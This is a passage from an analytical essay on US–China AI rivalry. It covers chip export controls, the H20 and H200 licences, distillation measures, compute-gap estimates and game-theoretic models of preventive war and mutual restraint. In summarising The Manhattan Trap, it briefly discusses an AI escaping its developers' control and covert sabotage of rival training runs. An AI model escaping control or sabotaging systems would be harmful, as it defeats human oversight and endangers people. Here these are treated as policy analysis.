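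A state that expects sabotage also has reason to hide its largest datacentres, and if it does, no inspector can confirm that it is keeping a promise to slow down. So far, though, Chinese developers have mostly published their models, which also helps protect them against containment because, as China Daily observes, openly shared algorithms are much harder to restrict than chips. This openness may not last. According to a Financial Times headline of 21 July 2026, which appears in Hoover Institution's *AI's Wider Availability Is Good for China*, Beijing was consulting companies on ways to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and best start-ups.

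China dominates the supply of minerals that chipmakers need, so it can retaliate by withholding them. Arcesati notes that Beijing has restricted mineral exports. If the aim was to slow American AI, that would be suppression by the same definition that covers the American chip controls. If Beijing wanted leverage to get those controls lifted, it was threatening the US in response to suppression. The effect on an American chip buyer is much the same either way. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the winner-takes-all view of AI could help bring about a war, possibly over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

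Suspicion also affects negotiation. Before the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, said that Beijing approached the subject as an adversary, not as a partner in a humanitarian mission. In Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, which relays a New York Times report, he interprets Chen as telling foreigners that China will never trade its political security for an international safety agreement. A government with that attitude would find it hard to accept the inspectors that most of the American proposals require.

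Washington could lower *q* by promising to tolerate Chinese frontier laboratories, but none of the American presidential documents from October 2024 to October 2026 makes that promise. A Chinese planner has to prepare for the possibility that America would close those laboratories, and will find Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's proposals much more explicit than the official texts.

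## Measures already taken to slow Chinese AI

To judge what the United States would do with an overwhelming lead in AI, Chinese planners can look at what it has done with its present lead in chips. The chip controls are better evidence than speeches because they have cost American companies a large market. McGuire (2025) notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls began. Actions also show which aim a government puts first. It can say that it wants both the largest market share and the longest lead, but it has to choose between them whenever Nvidia asks to sell China a better chip. Because actions are a poor guide to motive, the official explanations of the controls matter as well.

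### Thresholds, tools and rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets performance thresholds for chips. A company needs a licence to send China a chip above the threshold, and BIS can refuse it. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 carries out about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the TPP is the same.

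Chip designers can avoid export limits by building chips that fall just below them. The first US export rule, in October 2022, stopped sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. It covered only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800. The October 2023 rule dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had less than a sixth of the processing power of its H200.

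China could escape a chip ban by making its own chips, so America and its allies also restrict the machines it would need. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that since 2019 the Netherlands has barred the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023 the Netherlands extended the ban to the best of the older deep-ultraviolet machines. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened Washington's claim to control goods that foreigners make with American technology, and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, still makes processors for Huawei on deep-ultraviolet machines, but industry insiders estimate that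 only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent.

Chips can also reach China through third countries. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* describes how the rule divided countries into three groups: the United States and 18 close allies, which faced no limit on chips; a large middle group, which had quotas; and countries such as China and Russia, which could have none. The rule also restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

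The export rules left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The October 2023 rule forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian datacentres on chips they could not legally import.

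A new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a datacentre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit also covers linked datacentres, and chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, less than 0.3 percent of xAI's Colossus datacentre in Memphis, which McGuire put at the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. The rule therefore applies to far less computing power than frontier training uses. But it exempts the recommender systems that shops and social media companies use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips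 Abroad* (2026) reports, so its drafters made some effort to spare ordinary business.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025, two months after Amodei had called for a ban, the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. In July it said it would grant licences. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote that the administration had approved only limited quantities. China then refused to let some of the chips in, which McGuire thinks was almost certainly a tactic to get better ones.

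On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not exceed half the quantity that American customers received for domestic use, or reduce the supply available to those customers. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25 percent tariff.

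By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It approved all the chips Tencent requested, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 Alibaba requested (Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, 2026). None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200 so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

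The Chinese government was now a greater obstacle to getting Nvidia's H200 chips into China than the American government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August China was admitting the chips case by case and making ByteDance and Tencent keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why, while about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

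### The bills before Congress

Members of both parties want to take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips much as it can block arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Lau and colleagues report that a revised version would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying or remotely using the most advanced chips. The MATCH Act would give allied countries eight months to stop selling China most of the deep-ultraviolet machines it can still buy. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location.

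The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained all three bills, and that the White House had helped draft them but had not endorsed them. In early December Congress had still not settled the final text. The bills gained some of their momentum from a New York Times report that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore datacentre company, to be a Chinese asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing called the allegation unfounded. Support that grows because of a scandal is weak evidence of what Congress thinks America should do with a lead in AI.

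### Distillation and access to models

A laboratory short of chips can still use the internet to train its models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Besides the promises in Trump's June memorandum, Anthropic mentions a White House memo on distillation and a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously. The usual justification for such measures is that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts and harvest what American companies paid to create. Stopping them would slow the laboratories that rely on this cheap shortcut.

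Commercial self-defence is enough to explain these measures, since a company has good reason to stop others from copying its models even if its only competitors are in California. But Anthropic also supports the measures because they can "materially extend a democratic lead". It expects tighter chip controls to make distillation harder, because a laboratory needs computing power to train on the answers it has collected.

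The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models went further, because it covered honest foreign customers as well as fraudulent ones. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* takes the order as a sign that export controls are starting to cover AI systems themselves.

| Measure | Stated purpose | Predictable effect on Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rules, October 2022 and October 2023 | To keep China from chips "critical for military advantage" | None of them can legally buy the best chips, whatever they would use them for |
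| Tool and memory rules, December 2024 | To protect American security by delaying China's advanced AI and chip industry | They can buy fewer and worse Chinese chips |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | To keep advanced AI in trusted hands | Less smuggling and renting, had anyone enforced it |
| H200 licences, January 2026 | To strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" | They get more computing power |
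| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | To stop companies from getting round existing controls | They need permission to rent large clusters abroad |
| Measures against distillation | To protect American developers from fraud | They lose a cheap way to catch up |

### What officials said the controls were for

Three weeks before the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was discussing export controls, so he meant that America would keep its lead partly by withholding technology.

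Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that America's security measures were not designed to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation, though they might have economic effects. When BIS announced later revisions to the 2023 rules, it likewise described the restricted chips as military.

Sullivan's and Yellen's statements are consistent if a government can hold back a few technologies and leave the rest of the economy alone. That is harder with AI than with a missile component, because China wants to use AI in its factories, clinics and schools. Officials could have known that the controls would slow those uses without wanting to harm them.

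Yellen's assurance was about China's modernisation as a whole, and there is good evidence that slowing its AI was a goal. McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, writes that the 2022 restrictions were meant to maximise America's advantage "by hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale". He doesn't limit this to military models. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a client note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the December 2024 rules as "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI". The firm was explaining the rules to exporters, so it had little reason to exaggerate their purpose.

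The controls on chipmaking tools also suggest that the United States meant to slow Chinese AI in general. A government that worried only about American chips in Chinese weapons would have less reason to stop Chinese laboratories from using Chinese chips. The tool controls do not prove this intent by themselves, because the government could reply that Chinese chips would end up in weapons too. Together with Sullivan's remark and McGuire's account, however, they make it likely that the Biden administration intended the general slowdown. In 2026, Anthropic said outright that it wanted tighter controls to further limit China's computing power and slow its progress.

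### Estimates of the effect

To support its case, Anthropic says that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and that America could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

The Huawei figures come from McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, published in December 2025. He multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips, taken from its own public plans, by the number he assumed it would make. He assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2027, and that Huawei would make 2 million and 4 million, twice his median estimates. Anthropic therefore quotes the case most favourable to Huawei. On his median assumptions, Huawei's share falls to 1 percent by 2027.

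Studies using other methods reach roughly similar estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated from the supply of high-bandwidth memory that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress estimated Huawei's production at 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026.

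But these figures compare annual production, and laboratories also use chips that they bought earlier, smuggled or rent abroad. Nvidia also sells to the whole world. The gap is much smaller when measured by the chips each country has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that America would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, about three to one, with a larger gap in computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put America's share of the world's advanced chips at about 75 percent in 2024 and China's at 15 percent, or five to one.

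The elevenfold advantage is harder to check. Anthropic attributes it to "one study" that it does not name in its text, so the study's assumptions about smuggling, renting and Chinese production are unclear. The figure is also a projection of what would happen if America strengthened its restrictions, so it does not measure the present gap or what existing controls have achieved.

By McGuire's figures, the computing power behind a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If models depended on compute alone, a *k*-to-one advantage in compute would give a lead of roughly 12 × ln *k* / ln 4.2 months. That is a little over 13 months at five to one and about 20 at eleven to one, so tighter controls might add six or seven months to the lead. Chinese models are closer than either figure implies.

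The controls are only one cause of the gap. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Multiplied together, these differences give American companies 6.4 times as much new computing power. Without the controls, the same spending would still give them four times as much. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites limited capital, especially at startups, as a cause.

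McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend so little mainly because they can't get the chips. If he is right, the controls also explain much of the spending gap. Alibaba's request for 950,000 chips suggests he is right about the largest companies, but a startup without investors would not have bought many chips even if they had been available.

### Leaks and self-sufficiency

One argument against the controls is that restricted chips still reach China. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Huawei's 910C processor uses two dies, so this was enough for up to 1.5 million processors, or nearly four years of production at the highest rate publicly estimated for 2025. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company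 Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion in servers containing advanced chips to China.

Anthropic says Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, despite the shortage of chips, because of the leaks and distillation. This may be correct, but it makes it hard to test whether the controls work, since a growing gap can be taken as evidence that they do and a steady one as evidence that they need to be tighter. The remote-access rule is a better test because Chinese laboratories should fall noticeably further behind under it if rented chips were what kept them close.

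Others think the controls will make China stop needing American chips sooner. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares them with a 1998 law he voted for that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them that way. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, but gives no source. Hindustan Times reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Chinese toolmakers now win more than a quarter of their home market, up from less than a tenth in 2021.

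This growth starts from a low base. At 572,000 chips in six months, Huawei would make about 1.1 million in a year. That is close to the million in McGuire's median case, which still leaves Huawei far behind Nvidia. China had also begun spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that without the controls, SMIC could have used ASML's best machines to become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips.

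The controls can therefore make China more self-sufficient and less capable at the same time. Someone who wants to slow Chinese AI until 2030 may accept that trade-off, but it is a bad one for someone who expects the contest to last for decades or who judges success by market share.

### Denial with exceptions

All of the restrictions are forms of denial, the second of the five steps. None of them requires China to limit its research, and none damages its datacentres. Any coercion in the MATCH Act would fall on allies such as the Netherlands, which could face wider American controls if they refused to cooperate. The act would also press them to stop servicing machines that Chinese factories already own, which is closer to disabling equipment than refusing to sell it is. Because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are widely used in cars and household electronics,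 a ban on the older machines would affect industries that have little to do with frontier AI.

The chip sales are the best evidence against a settled policy of suppression. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would represent about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026. The 880,000 chips that Washington approved would then represent about 2.6 percent if all were H200s. That is about two-thirds of the computing power Huawei would produce that year in McGuire's high case, and more than it would produce in his median case. A government determined to slow every Chinese laboratory would not have offered them so much. Its chief export official also would not have pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, as Kessler did according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

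The approvals had several possible motives. One may have been market share, since Kessler's talk of an American "ecosystem" is close to Sacks's market-share test. Nvidia had also lobbied for months, the government would take its 25 percent, and Trump wanted a trade deal with Xi. Any of these would mean the administration cared about something more than the length of the American lead. The small number of chips that arrived doesn't show otherwise, because Beijing kept many of them out.

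The sales were also consistent with keeping China behind. Washington declined to sell a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, refused most of Alibaba's request, and capped exports at half of what American customers received. In late 2026, the H200 was two generations older than Nvidia's latest products. This resembles the policy Sullivan had rejected in 2022, which was to stay a couple of generations ahead and sell anything older.

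BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. A president who controls exports through licences can tighten restrictions one month and trade them away the next. The permanent ban in the revised OVERWATCH Act would end that flexibility for the most advanced chips. A future president would need Congress to change the law before offering them to Beijing in return for limits on AI.

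## Whether seeking superiority commits a state to halting rivals

A permanent ban on selling China the best chips would make sense if America could stay ahead only by holding China back for good. Some critics of the race go further and think that a state seeking AI superiority must eventually halt its rival's program. That conclusion follows only if five assumptions are true.

1. The leader wants superiority that lasts.
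2. A rival left alone would catch up, or would reach a capability that is dangerous whoever is ahead.
3. The leader finds that outcome unacceptable.
4. The leader can halt the rival at a cost it can bear.
5. Nothing milder than a halt would do.

If all five are true for a leader that acts on its aims, it will halt its rival. Someone who rejects one of the five avoids that conclusion but can still support suppression. For instance, someone who thinks chip controls are enough rejects the fifth and still wants to slow the rival down.

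### How long the lead has to last

People who want America to lead in technology and customers do not need a permanent lead, because a country can win the largest share of a market again every year. People who want a lead for safety need it only until the safety work is done. The wish for lasting superiority is clearest in Aschenbrenner's deal, which has no end date, in the "eternal 1991" that Amodei hoped for in 2024, and in the monopoly strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject.

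A permanent lead can be small. A country could stay three months ahead for fifty years while its rival's laboratories flourished, and it would have the "enduring" advantage that the June 2026 memorandum calls for, though perhaps not a "decisive" one. But even a temporary lead can require nearly halting the rival's program if making AI safe takes much longer than the lead allows. How long a country wants to stay ahead therefore determines how long a halt would last, but not whether one is necessary.

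### Whether a rival left alone would catch up

Suppose AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every four months in both countries, and the rival is six months behind. The leader is then always 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the rival.

If AI speeds up its own development, growth may be faster than exponential. A simple example is hyperbolic growth, in which capability is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date in months and *T* is the date when the formula becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival six months behind on the same curve has a capability of 1/(*T* + 6 − *t*), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's rises as *t* approaches *T*.

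| Months before *T* | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's, hyperbolic growth | The same, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.8 |

On the hyperbolic curve, the leader pulls away without interfering with the rival. But real growth can't become infinite, so the leader must reach a limit at some point before *T*. The rival reaches the same limit about six months later, unless the leader has made its advantage permanent by then.

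The rival is also six months behind on either curve. If the leader can design a new pathogen in March, the rival can design it in September, even if the leader can do much more by then. Fast growth should therefore reassure someone who fears that the rival will catch up, but not someone who fears what the rival could do while still behind.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, applies the same mathematics to whole economies. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, so growth keeps accelerating and the largest economy grows fastest. In the simplest version, the leader ends up with more than 99 percent of world output. It would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm.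 Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

Trade complicates this because America produces only about a quarter of the world's output, and the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought, citing Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution, thinks AI could raise America's share to about 70 percent, and America and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, especially chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first. But if an economy could double in a year or less, its government might think the dominance that followed was worth a short slump.

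Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle to the leading country outgrowing the rest. A country behind the frontier can study the leader's discoveries instead of having to make them itself. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Most of the world's factories and skilled workers are also outside America. American companies would compete to sell AI to, say, a German manufacturer, which would then build the new robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks America and its allies would most likely do this by extending the current chip controls.

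That condition is awkward for a peaceful route to dominance, because withholding technology to keep others behind is still suppression, even if the leader doesn't close any laboratories. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader answered that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets. He thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone if the others did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo.

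This proviso may not hold. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman doubt that a country could gain a decisive military advantage by gradually pulling ahead, because the losing states would see it coming and could intervene long before then. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. A leader can outgrow its rivals peacefully only if they see that they are becoming irrelevant and don't try to stop it.

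### Why a rival's promises might not be enough

A leading state that expects its rival to catch up could ask for a promise of good behaviour instead of shutting down the rival's laboratories. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained that such promises can fail because of what he called a commitment problem. War is costly, so two states should always be able to find a division of what they are disputing that both prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to respecting that division later, so a state that is losing strength may fight while its chances are good.

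In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, for ever. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. Let *p*₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, *p*₂ its higher chance in all later periods, *c* the declining state's cost of war, and *δ* the weight that both states give to the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks now if

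*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

Roughly, it attacks if its coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of war.

Suppose China would have a 20 percent chance of beating America today and a 50 percent chance later, that *δ* is 0.9, and that war would reduce America's payoff by 2. Holding everything forever is then worth 10. If America fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. If it waits, China will be able to demand 70 percent of the stakes in every later period, because America would do no better by fighting. Even if China conceded everything in the first period, waiting would be worth only 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 to America. The left side of the condition is 0.25 and the right side is 0.02, so America attacks.

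If China left America 70 percent permanently, the arrangement would be worth 7 to America and 3 to China, and both would prefer it to war. China would be willing to promise this, but nobody could enforce the promise once China had grown stronger.

In this model the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival. An American president who was sure of China's motives and believed it would never start a war could therefore still want to stop its AI program, because a stronger China would drive harder bargains over Taiwan or trade. Fearon's historical case is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was strong enough to do as it liked there. Fearon does not think this reasoning produced the war by itself, but that it made German leaders more willing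 to run a risk they were already running for other reasons.

AI could make the problem worse by shifting power quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory, says that a country which alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier treaties, and the guarantees in Aschenbrenner's deal have the same weakness.

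The country that is losing relative power has the motive to attack. If the rival is catching up, that country is the leader. If the leader is pulling away, it is the rival, which can expect worse peace terms each month because nobody can enforce the leader's promises. A state that expected to win by outgrowing its rival would therefore lack the preventive motive Fearon describes for halting it, although it might still want to disarm the rival to avoid being attacked first.

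### What a halt would cost

In the numerical example, America attacks unless the cost of war is at least 7, or seven-tenths of everything at stake. When the cost exceeds 5, the formula needs adjusting, because China can later demand everything but no more. Waiting is then worth only 1 to America, while fighting is worth 8 minus the cost. A nuclear war would surely cost more than 7. Spoiling a training run with malware might cost far less, if it succeeded and stayed secret.

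In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, partly because nobody could rehearse a disarming strike. The defender could also move its weapons at random, cut its systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear peer.

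If Fearon is right, a leader cannot easily force a rival to stop, and it has less to fear if the rival catches up, because the leader's own deterrent will still work. This removes two premises of the case for halting rivals by force. Fearon is more concerned that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. A leader with this worry would care much more about whether foreign laboratories prevent misuse and theft than about whether they are catching up.

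Leaders act on what they believe, however. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could cause a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. He also notes that victims may be unable to tell who carried out a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination, which weakens any threat to retaliate. A leader might therefore expect to halt a rival's program covertly with little risk of retaliation. That risk would seem greater if the leader believed rivals' threats to sabotage the leader's own datacentres.

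Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. They judged the probability low in absolute terms, but thought a state more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A possible reason is that AGI would give its owner easier ways to attack and an advantage to protect. According to a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. Aschenbrenner holds most of these beliefs, but seeing the race as a contest for market share doesn't require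 any of them.

### Whether mutual restraint would be enough

*The Manhattan Trap* tries to rebut the argument for racing using that argument's own premises. Katzke and Futerman assume, without endorsing it, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that if these assumptions hold, the race itself threatens states' survival, for three reasons.

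- Rivals who understand what is coming have reason to attack the project before it is finished, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue. The leader can avoid this only if they haven't noticed, if it can deceive them about its progress, or if they think they can win. In the last case the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.
- An AI able to defeat every army would be fatal to its own country if it escaped control. The leap in ability that would make it decisive is also the kind of progress that leaves least time to learn how to control it.
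- Whoever controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, including the elected government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2, and holding back alone 0. If *q* is the chance that the other state will hold back, the expected value of restraint is 10*q* and that of racing is 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a state should hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine. Even imperfect inspectors could give each side that much confidence.

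The result depends heavily on the figure of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself, and if it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman set the figure low because of the three dangers, but someone who thought that America could control its AI and keep its democracy would set it much higher. They acknowledge that such a person might reason that a state would go ahead if it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own project and a 20 percent chance that its rival would build superintelligence if the state held back.

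Katzke and Futerman argue mainly against seeking superiority, so their argument does not show that a state could seek superiority and leave its rival alone. It does weaken the premise that the leader would have to impose a halt, because both states would rather stop together. They even doubt that an agreement would need much enforcement, since a state that trusted the other would not want to break it.

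This depends on inspectors being able to recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman think they could, and draw on a study by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. It found that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and the economy does not depend on it. Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful about AI. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, and suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable. Katzke and Futerman agree that AI in general would be very hard to control, but their argument depends on superintelligence being different. The difference could be small if companies reached superintelligence just by training one more commercial model.

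#### The Leuven model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when restraint would be in a state's own interest. Its model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, is the one The New Indian Express applied to Amodei's September essay. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. The other three parameters are Δ, the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard; *C*, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which falls on both states and can exceed 1; and *σ*, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

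Each state either pauses or races. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has no risk of causing one. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/*σ*)). If only one races, it gains a speed advantage of 0.15, measured on the same scale as Δ.

The table gives the values of *C*, calculated from the preprint's formulas, that produce each of the four outcomes when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1). The last column uses a gap of 0.2, at which the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

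| Outcome | What the states do | *C* if they are level | *C* if Δ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

With the gap at 0.2, the laggard therefore stops racing against a pausing frontrunner once it thinks a catastrophe would be 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 rather than 1, the threshold falls to 2.2. If instead *σ* is 0.2, it falls to 1.6, because the laggard is less sure that sprinting would achieve anything.

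The formulas also help assess the claim in The New Indian Express that cutting a laggard's chip supply does not end Subversion. Suppose chip controls widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.5. The laggard's threshold rises only slightly, from 3.6 to 4.1, so the newspaper is right that controls don't get it to stop. But the chance that a racing laggard beats a pausing frontrunner falls from 38 percent to 3 percent. A frontrunner that cares about who wins, not whether the laggard agrees to pause, can get most of what it wants from chip controls.

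Several of the model's assumptions limit how far it applies to halting a rival. Neither state can attack, sabotage or withhold anything from the other. Each chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other cheats. One state still goes on to win under a "pause", so development does not stop in the ordinary sense. The game also ends when the first state succeeds, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. The model therefore does not cover what the winner would do about the loser's laboratories, which is the subject of the five premises.

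Roussel and colleagues also chose the 15 percent figure after looking at several surveys, although The New Indian Express calls it a survey median. Median estimates in those surveys are often around 5 percent for human extinction and higher for wider catastrophes. They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing expert letters, opinion polls, the international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. Those are fair signs of concern, but American policy has since changed direction. According to The New Indian Express, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September 2026. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

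#### Other ways to live with a rival

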